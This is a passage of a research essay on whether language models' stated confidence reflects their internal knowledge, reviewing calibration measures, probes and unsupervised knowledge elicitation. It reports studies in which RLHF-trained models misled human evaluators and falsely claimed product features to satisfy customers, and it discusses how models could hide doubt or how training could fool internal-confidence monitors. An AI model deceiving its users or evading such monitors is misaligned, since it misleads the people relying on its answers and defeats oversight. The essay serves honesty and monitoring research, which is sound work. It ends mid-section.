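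People may contribute to this by disliking doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model's average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with added expressions of certainty, and −1.86 for statements with expressions of uncertainty. The human choices in the data showed a bias against uncertainty but no preference for certainty.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies that need no additional correct answers. One rewards the model for stating high confidence when the reward model scores its answer above the recent average, and for stating low confidence when the score is below it. The other retrains the reward model to favour high confidence in answers that people preferred and low confidence in those they rejected. Both reduced calibration error on standard benchmarks. But both also teach a model to match its confidence to a reward model's or a person's judgement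 of the answer, as an evaluation simulator does. The benchmarks can't reveal this problem if the reward model usually judges their answers correctly.

The best-known evidence that models learn to persuade comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, then gave human evaluators three minutes to judge each answer. Training raised the approval rate by 9.4 percentage points with one reward model and by 6.0 with another, but accuracy barely changed. With the second reward model, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. A programming experiment gave similar results.

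A later check of the code undermined much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all. In their reproduction, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. When they used a newer model, let it reason step by step and supplied the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they tested only one of the three original set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

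In a response published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argued that cutting long texts is common in training software and that real evaluators don't have time to read long articles. The second point is relevant to questions humans can't check, where a judge also lacks the facts needed to test an argument. But in the original experiment the model usually lacked those facts too. It could learn to be persuasive, though it had little knowledge to hide. Giving the full story to the model but not to the reward model would test the problem of latent knowledge more directly.

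Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, came closer to testing this with a simulated shop. An assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only prices. After training for customer satisfaction, Llama-3-8B claimed far more often that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
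|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Here the model had the relevant facts, but its claims came to depend on them less. This is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction can make a model's claims diverge from what it has been told. It is weaker evidence about current systems, because the model is small and old and its training rewarded immediate satisfaction. The trained model also came closer to saying what would please customers than to reporting what people would believe.

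### A test that separates the two reporters

To test whether a model's stated confidence reflects what it knows or what people would believe, an evaluator needs claims that people predictably get wrong and whose truth is known from another source. Mathematical proofs would work well, because a mathematician could plant subtle errors in some and a computer could confirm that the others are sound. Referees would then judge all the proofs under the same conditions as the people who supplied the training feedback, to show which ones people get wrong.

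Suppose that 100 sound proofs and 100 flawed ones each persuade 90% of referees. A model that perfectly predicted the referees' verdicts would average 90% confidence on both groups. A model that honestly reported its own judgment, and could spot most of the errors, might average 95% on the sound proofs and 20% on the flawed ones. Because the groups have the same acceptance rate, any difference in confidence must come from something other than the expected verdict. A second panel of referees should confirm the rates, because some flawed proofs will have fooled the first panel by luck. The test should also ask for confidence in several wordings. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, changing only the prompt moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

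If the model gives both groups 90% confidence, it may be simulating referees, or it may have missed the errors itself. To tell which, the evaluator needs separate evidence of what the model knows. In the vault case, an accurate prediction of the tampered video is that evidence. For proofs, the evaluator could ask the model to find a mistake in each one. If it reliably locates the planted errors but still gives the flawed proofs 90% confidence, it is more likely to be simulating referees.

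A model could pass this test and still be a simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar plan, in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that copied the watchers would fail, but one that simulated a more careful person, who thinks of every trick the operator might use, would pass. It would go wrong only on tricks that no person could understand. AI assistants could help people devise harder tests, but a reporter could simulate a person with the same assistants.

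Comparing the model's stated confidence with its own predictions of human verdicts wouldn't solve this problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a disguised simulator that performs badly when asked to predict people, so its answers would look independent of human opinion. Passing the proof test is therefore evidence of honesty only for errors that the test's builders could plant and recognise.

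## What does a gap between internal and stated confidence show?

An evaluator who can see inside a model can compare its stated confidence with its internal confidence, without relying on planted errors. Suppose the model's stated confidence that van Eyck painted a disputed picture is 90%, but its internal confidence is 40%. Even though nobody knows who painted the picture, these figures can't both be the model's chance of being right.

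### Four measures of internal confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The simplest measure of internal confidence averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gives the formula

c = (1/T) Σ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here x is the question, y_t is the token in position t, y_<t is everything before it, and T is the number of tokens. If the tokens of "Jan van Eyck" have probabilities of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.97, the average is 84%, but the chance of producing the whole name is 55% (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.97). The average is higher because it gives equal weight to the words that are easy to predict once the model has written "Jan". On multiple-choice questions, evaluators avoid this problem by comparing only the probabilities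 of the option letters.

Another measure uses the model's judgement of its own answer. The evaluator shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". If "True" gets 54% and "False" gets 18%, with the rest spread over other words, the model's estimate that its answer is true is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18), or 75%. This avoids a weakness of token probability, which can be low just because the model could have phrased the same answer in several ways.

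Semantic entropy deals with phrasing by counting meanings. The evaluator samples several answers, uses a second model to group those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If seven of ten answers name van Eyck and three name a follower, the entropy is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed, so higher entropy means lower confidence.

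A supervised probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers record the activations h at a fixed point for thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the weights w and b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

predicts which answers are right. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes on 10,000 trivia questions, using the activations just before the answer. They tested two reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. The probes' expected calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence.

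Only the supervised probe needs ground truth to produce a number. An evaluator can calculate the other three measures on a question nobody can answer, but usually needs ground truth to interpret them. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 questions with known answers to calibrate GPT-4o's output probabilities. The best correction divided the raw scores behind those probabilities by 4.1, which would turn 99% into about 75% on a question with two options. Without the known answers, an evaluator could tell which of two answers had the higher probability, but not how often answers at 99% are right.

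Some measures require knowing the correct answers, even though their names suggest otherwise. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 on trivia questions for a "self-consistency" measure that counts how many of ten sampled answers are correct. Nobody could calculate this for an unchecked question. Ordinary agreement among samples needs no answer key, but it separated right answers from wrong ones much less well in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues.

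### A check that needs no answers

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends flagging answers with high stated confidence and low internal confidence, then declining to answer or drawing more samples. Like a consistency check, this works only if both figures estimate the same probability.

The August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability, a measure of internal confidence, in 30 open models, almost all with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On eight classification tasks, the average correlation between the two across questions was very weak, at 0.135. When the team averaged the figures for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the correlation across questions.

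The link between token probability and stated confidence is weak partly because neither varies much. Models trained to follow instructions often had token probabilities near 100% and stated scores near the top of the scale. Adding irrelevant praise, criticism or nonsense remarks to the prompt also raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probability.

Small models don't state a consistent level of confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared three ways of asking five Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters how confident they were: a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels, and an option to pass when a wrong answer would lose points. Rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet they passed on 27% of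 those questions. An evaluator may therefore find a gap between internal and stated confidence with one format but not another.

### Is internal confidence the better guide?

A low internal figure is a useful warning only if it tracks errors better than the stated figure does. The strongest case that it does comes from *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026), which found that wrong answers tended to get higher stated confidence than right ones in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The test included trick questions, such as ones about invented syndromes and conference talks that never happened, so the result may not hold for ordinary questions.

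Two other studies used different kinds of models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on models that forecast world events. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) studied larger chat models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether an answer was right.

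| Models | Stated confidence | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, 4–8 billion parameters (Mason and Anand) | 0.28–0.36 | 0.76 (token entropy) |
| Gemma 3 4B (Cacioli) | 0.55 | 0.70 (token entropy), 0.81 (probe) |
| Forecasting model, 8 billion parameters (Sarfati and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.76 (probe) |
| Qwen3-14B, questions about named entities (Xi and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.91 (probe) |
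| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting (Sarfati and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.78 (probe) |
| Four chat models, 27 billion parameters or more where known (Kumaran) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 (token probability) |

Internal confidence was usually a better guide than stated confidence, but not always. Mason and Anand found that token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was inverted for citations. It was lower when models produced fake references than when they produced real ones. An evaluator who knew that a signal was inverted could reverse it, but would need ground truth to find that out.

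The 8-billion-parameter forecaster's probe ranked answers no better than its stated confidence did. The probe was much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093, but Sarfati and colleagues had fitted only the probe to known outcomes. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they also used known answers to adjust a model's stated confidence. The stated confidence then had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143, although the probe still ranked answers better. A well-calibrated probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has an accurate estimate it fails to state, because some of the probe's accuracy comes from the known answers used to fit it.

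A probe may also detect hard questions instead of wrong answers. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, their probe for Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of only 0.65. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. *Measurement Validity* reports a related problem with probes that predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. For most of the factual question sets, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the earliest successful probe, so what looks like internal doubt may be little more than a reaction to the topic or phrasing.

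### Two readings of one signal

Kumaran and colleagues tested how models use their confidence. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first requiring an answer and then allowing the models to decline. Stated confidence and calibrated token probability correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4. Each measure helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after controlling for the other.

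The team also read Gemma's activations just before it answered. These predicted both stated confidence and token probability, and contained information about each that the other lacked. The team concludes that the two measures each capture only part of an internal confidence signal. To test whether this signal affects behaviour, the researchers added activation patterns associated with high or low confidence while Gemma was working. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence pattern.

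This is good evidence that internal confidence helps cause abstention, but it doesn't show that Gemma's activations reliably indicate which answers are right. A probe of the same activations predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated token probability.

Kumaran's later study suggests that stated confidence measures something slightly different from the chance of being right. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and then chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13 when models rated their confidence by picking from labelled levels. For calibrated token probability, the difference was only 0.02. The pattern for stated confidence also appeared in four reasoning models. On this account, a stated confidence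 of 90% partly reflects how willing the model is to give its answer, which can be high even when the answer is a guess.

In the same study, stated confidence added very little information about whether the answer was right once calibrated token probability was known (a median of 2% of what all the confidence signals together could explain). If this holds more widely, most of the proposed check's warning comes from the low token probability, and the gap between it and stated confidence adds little.

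Smaller models may have trouble turning a useful internal signal into a stated number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found one direction in the activations that tracked accuracy and another that tracked stated confidence. The two were almost at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04), so moving along one barely changed the other. When a model answered and rated its confidence in the same reply, related directions were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. This is a reason to ask for confidence in a separate message.

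However, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a model computes its stated confidence while answering, stores it just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked instead of simply inventing it. The stored signal also contains information that token probabilities lack.

The gap may shrink as models improve. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder asked models ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra about kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they made 16 requests, including one for a probability and 13 for decisions such as whether to screen a patient or accept a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief from a model's replies and used it to predict a reply they had left out. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided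 more than 90% of this predictive power. It provided much less in weak models, whose decisions also changed depending on whether the same choice was presented as a bet or as a threshold.

Capable models therefore tend to act on the probabilities they state. But Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from replies rather than activations, so their method can't detect a model whose words and decisions agree but conflict with its internal signals. An evaluation simulator that behaved consistently would also do well on this test.

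### The four combinations

| Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model has good evidence, or both figures reflect the same mistake |
| Low | High | The model conceals doubt, converts it badly into a number, or states its readiness to commit |
| High | Low | The model hedges out of habit, conceals knowledge, or finds the wording easy to predict but doubts the claim |
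| Low | Low | The model lacks evidence, or both figures are too low |

When internal and stated confidence are both high, comparing them won't reveal a wrong answer. The model with the false date for the van Eyck panel, for instance, could have high token probabilities and give the same date in every sample. A supervised probe might catch the error if its training questions included similar mistakes, but nobody can confirm that they did for an unchecked question. Fake citations can also go undetected, because models can write them fluently and state high confidence in them.

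The check flags answers with low internal confidence and high stated confidence. This gap is a reason to look for more evidence, though the answer may still be right. An evaluator who used token probability should first try semantic entropy, in case the probability was only split among different phrasings of the same answer.

When internal confidence is high and stated confidence is low, a user may dismiss a good answer. A model might understate its confidence because training rewarded caution, or because it gains something by appearing less capable. *Measurement Validity* counted 90 of these cases and 9 of overclaiming, using 50% as the line between high and low. That comparison is skewed because stated confidence had first been calibrated, and in eight of nine groups of questions it never rose above 50%, so no answer in those groups could count as overclaiming. The average difference between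 stated confidence and agreement among samples was close to zero. The number of cases of each kind depends on where the evaluator draws the line, and unchecked questions have no known answers to help place it.

Low internal and stated confidence together are consistent with a model that doesn't know the answer and reports this honestly. The answer could still be correct, because a model may underrate a correct answer that looks odd. In that case, rephrasing the question may not help.

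### Concealment or a poor readout?

A gap alone is weak evidence of concealment, because gaps are common in models that have no apparent reason to conceal anything. Suppose a model conceals doubt in 1% of its answers, and the check flags 90% of those answers and 40% of the rest. Only about 2% of the flagged answers would involve concealment. None of the studies above gave a model a reason to hide its doubts, so they measure the check's false alarms better than its ability to catch deception.

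An evaluator can get better evidence about what causes the gap by changing the model's incentives. When the model has something to gain from sounding sure, the gap should widen if the model is concealing doubt, but stay about the same if it is just bad at converting its confidence into a number. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct answers to make this comparison, but does need a control prompt with a similar tone, because Zhang and colleagues found that even irrelevant remarks can raise stated confidence.

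Sarfati and colleagues describe their probe as a "lie detector", but they tested it on mismatches between a forecaster's stated probability and its written reasoning. They removed news articles from the forecaster's prompt one at a time. In 107 of the 460 cases where this clearly changed the stated probability, the written reasoning did not change beyond ordinary variation. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. This shows that a probe can register an influence that the reasoning omits, but not that it can detect a false stated probability, because the stated probability moved too.

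### Training the gap away

A developer could penalise a model for the squared difference between its stated confidence s and its internal confidence c:

penalty = (s − c)²

If a model states 90% and its internal confidence is 40%, the penalty is 0.25. Training can remove the penalty by lowering the stated figure to 40%, as the developer intends, or by changing the activations so that the internal measure reads 90%. If human evaluators also reward answers that sound confident, changing the activations gets a higher reward, because the model can keep stating 90%. The gap then disappears without any improvement in calibration, and the evaluator can no longer use it as a warning.

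Xi and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the target in advance. They replaced the confidence figures in a model's sampled answers with scores from a probe, then trained a base version of the model on the edited text, so training could not reduce the loss by changing the scores. For Qwen3-14B, expected calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar sets of factual questions. But the model learned to state what the probe would estimate, so it may also copy the probe's errors on questions unlike those used in training. Agreement between the model's stated confidence and the probe would then show that the training had worked, but would provide little independent support for the answer.

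The choice of training examples matters too. Cacioli first trained Gemma 3 4B only on questions where its most common answer was right, so nearly every target was 95% confidence. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Adding the questions it got wrong raised the AUROC to 0.774, but accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The model also almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and only 77% of its answers at 95% were right.

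Miao and Ungar instead left the model's weights unchanged. They read its internal estimate of accuracy and adjusted its activations while it stated its confidence, which cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. Because the weights don't change, the internal signal remains available for monitoring. The probe that reads the signal still has to learn from questions with known answers.

Mason and Anand argue that a model can't easily fake token entropy, because the same probabilities determine what it writes. They limit this claim to ordinary training and leave open whether training aimed at entropy could break its link with correctness. Penalising the gap between internal and stated confidence would be training of that kind. A model could lower its semantic entropy by repeating the same wrong answer in every sample. Sarfati and colleagues likewise leave open whether training on a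 probe's signal would improve or degrade that signal. Developers could check for degradation with a second probe that isn't used in the model's training, but they could test this probe only on questions with known answers, even if they had trained it without labels.

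## Can a model's knowledge be read out without answers to hard questions?

A supervised probe learns from answers labelled right or wrong, but nobody can label answers to the hardest questions. Researchers have tried two ways around this. Unsupervised elicitation means searching inside the model, without labels, for a pattern that behaves as truth should. Easy-to-hard generalisation means training a probe on questions people can check, in the hope that it will also work on questions they can't.

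### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known unsupervised probe, contrast-consistent search. The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and does the same for the "No" statements. Whether a statement is true should then be one of the main differences left.

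A linear probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1. Let p₊ be its number for the "Yes" statement and p₋ its number for the "No" statement. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first part of the loss is the negation check. A probe that always answers 0.5 would pass it, so the second part penalises pairs in which neither number is close to 0. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if both answers are 0.5, and zero if one is 1 and the other is 0.

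The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", since a probe that gave 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one would also have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation was more accurate, which requires known answers, but they also describe a way to choose without them.

The researchers tested six older models on ten sets of questions and left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the sets. The probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a supervised probe. They then put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect on the models, so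 the unusual prompt may have confused UnifiedQA instead of leading it to copy the errors. That weakens the evidence that the probe had found knowledge the model was no longer reporting.

### Truth and Alice's opinion

Suppose each prompt describes a painting and mentions whether a critic called Alice thinks it is genuine. A probe for truth would give 1 to "genuine" and 0 to "not genuine" for every genuine painting. A probe for Alice's opinion would do the same for every painting she thinks is genuine. Alice never thinks a painting is both genuine and not genuine, so the probe for her opinion also has a loss of zero, even if she is wrong about half the paintings.

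Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this holds for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − h]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The feature could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. The loss therefore can't identify truth, and what the probe learns depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Results from a simpler method by Burns and colleagues support this. The method ignores the consistency rule and uses the direction along which the paired activations differ most (their first principal component), yet it was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as the full method.

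Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added a statement, chosen at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting whether the review itself was positive. When the prompts ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by that last word. In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Supervised probes worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers.

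Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the last word of the prompt, rather than her beliefs as such. Either way, the score does not measure the model's knowledge.

Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model will be as consistent as truth, so people could go through them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Another could be what a human evaluator would conclude, which is what an evaluation simulator reports. Adding more consistency rules may not help to single out the truth, because a character's beliefs can be just as coherent.

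### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a different requirement, that the labels should be easy to predict from one another. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It searches for the set of true and false labels with the highest

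score = α × Σ ln P(label i, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where α sets the weight of the first term. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that are both marked true. It keeps the new label if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck early. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

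| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which blogger is a man | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The supplied labels were correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they came from one human rater per example. The last row is the most relevant to questions people judge badly, because human annotators were right only 60% of the time on that task. The method did no better than guessing when the researchers decided that any poem mentioning the sun was better than one that didn't, since nothing in the model connected the sun with quality. Wen and colleagues therefore limit their claim to concepts already salient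 to the model.

A later paper by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, makes these results less impressive. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule relied on the correct answers, because it required two replies to have the same label exactly when their correct labels matched. One obviously false reply could therefore reveal the correct labels of several others. Much simpler methods also did nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. The examples apparently helped mainly by making the task clear.

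Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Only an evaluator with the answers could have known to stop at the peak.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory in which such methods succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of whatever produced the data. That condition may hold for school mathematics. But if most human writing on a subject repeats the same mistake, the most coherent set of labels could include it.

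### From easy questions to hard ones

Labels on easy questions can rule out some wrong features. If Alice is sometimes wrong about questions people can check, a probe trained on the correct answers will learn not to follow her.

Early results were promising. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In Bob's addition problems, for example, the models accepted a sum whose first digit was one too high. The team trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe identified correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to give Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on correct answers in Alice's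 prompts. It closed about three quarters of the gap between those two probes, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions. The main advantage of an unsupervised method is that it can also learn from the hard questions, but contrast-consistent search closed only 15% of the gap when trained on all the data.

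The quirky models were a favourable case because each had learned to answer the same kind of question correctly for Alice. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, but some on later layers followed the answer the model was about to give, which matches the truth on Alice's questions.

More recent studies show that success depends on what makes a question hard. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) started with simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and then added steps. A harder statement might be that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, which requires the same kind of knowledge plus counting. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on other simple facts, at least in the middle layers, but did much worse when a statement required a few extra steps of reasoning. This is discouraging for open conjectures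 and long proofs, which are hard mostly because of the reasoning.

A probe can also fail on questions no harder than those it was trained on. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines published probes trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y". On "smaller than" statements, the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time. The smaller model's probe apparently detected whether the first number was bigger. More varied training may help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models contain both general and specialised truth directions, and cites work in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets worked well on new tasks.

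### The 2026 stress tests

Most of the encouraging results came from tidy datasets, in which truth was the most prominent feature and true and false examples were about equally common. In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages. They compared unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on data with a competing feature:

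| Task | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct solution to a school mathematics problem | A professor's opinion, right or wrong at random | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| The same | Extra punctuation in one solution | Most stayed within 5 points |
| The same | A change of tense in one solution | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Judge whether a political statement is factually correct | Whether it is left-wing | All but one type of ensemble followed political leaning more closely |
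| Judge whether a news comment is sexually explicit | Whether it is toxic | All but one method followed toxicity about as closely or more |

The last two rows are more worrying than the first because the prompts named the property to judge, yet most methods tracked a different one. Political leaning and toxicity also occur naturally in such texts, so nobody had to add them as distractions.

Unbalanced data causes a separate problem. If every claim in the training set is true, each statement ending in "Yes" is true and each one ending in "No" is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false statements along with the difference between the two endings. As expected, contrast-consistent search did significantly worse when it was trained only on correct mathematical solutions. But it did at least as well as usual when it was trained only on incorrect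 ones, even though the same argument applies there.

The most realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, as they might be in practice, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. An easy-to-hard probe, trained only on comparisons of numbers, reached 0.87 in the larger of two models but 0.67 in the smaller. Unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because of distractions such as answer length, as Canavan and colleagues explain in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could separate some of them without detecting malware.

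The team tried combining methods, but no combination was reliable across the tests. Some ensembles pooled up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its success on the easy questions. A mixed method trained one probe on labelled easy questions and on the consistency loss for the hard ones. Ensembles built from principal components avoided the political distraction but not the toxic one. The team also saw no appreciable gain from the remedy in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately.

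The tests made the unsupervised probes look better than they were in one respect, because the team used known answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". But they may also have underestimated the probes, because all the models were versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 or 70 billion parameters and no post-training, and they judged each claim without reasoning in writing first. Post-training might make truth more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues found that a model trained to follow instructions was harder to distract, and that Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to do it. But training on human approval might instead make people's opinions more prominent. In the tests, the unsupervised methods were also often as confident about political claims with no objective answer as about mathematics.

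### What a probe's score can add

A score of 0.9 from contrast-consistent search does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that a statement is true. If a model is unsure and the probe gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.3 to its negation, the loss is 0.09, while scores of 1 and 0 would give a loss of 0. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty whether or not the model has good evidence. Burns and colleagues list calibration as work still to be done. As with other internal measures, converting the scores into probabilities requires questions whose answers have been checked.

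Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can still be useful as a second opinion when it is no more accurate than the model's own answers, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and checking shows that 80 are right. A probe flags 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones as doubtful. The answers it doesn't flag are then right 90% of the time (72 of 80), and those it flags only 40% of the time (8 of 20).

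An evaluator can check for some failures without knowing any answers, for example by changing the professor's opinion in the prompt and seeing whether the probe's score moves. If the score moves, the probe is responding to something other than truth. If it doesn't, the evaluator has ruled out only that one distraction, and the probe may still depend on a feature nobody has thought to vary.

An evaluator could miss such a failure. Suppose the same model gives 100 unchecked answers, again with 80 right, but the probe now tracks a feature unrelated to truth and flags 16 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones as doubtful. It still flags 20 answers, as before. The evaluator would put 90% confidence in the unflagged answers and 40% in the flagged ones, when both groups are right 80% of the time.

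## What happens when the forecaster can affect the outcome or cares about it?

If an evaluator can't reliably read a model's beliefs from its activations, giving the model a reason to report them honestly matters more. A proper scoring rule is supposed to provide that reason. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who worked on such rules in 1956, recalled in a letter that he had imagined paying a weatherman for advice and asked which payments would make the man give his actual probabilities (McCarthy, 1981). Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy's 1956 paper assumed neither the weatherman nor the person paying him could influence the weather.

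The weatherman must also care only about the payment. If he sells umbrellas, he may gain more by exaggerating the chance of rain than he loses on his score. An AI forecaster could fail to meet either condition, since people act on its forecasts, which can change the outcome, and it may have been trained to pursue other goals.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

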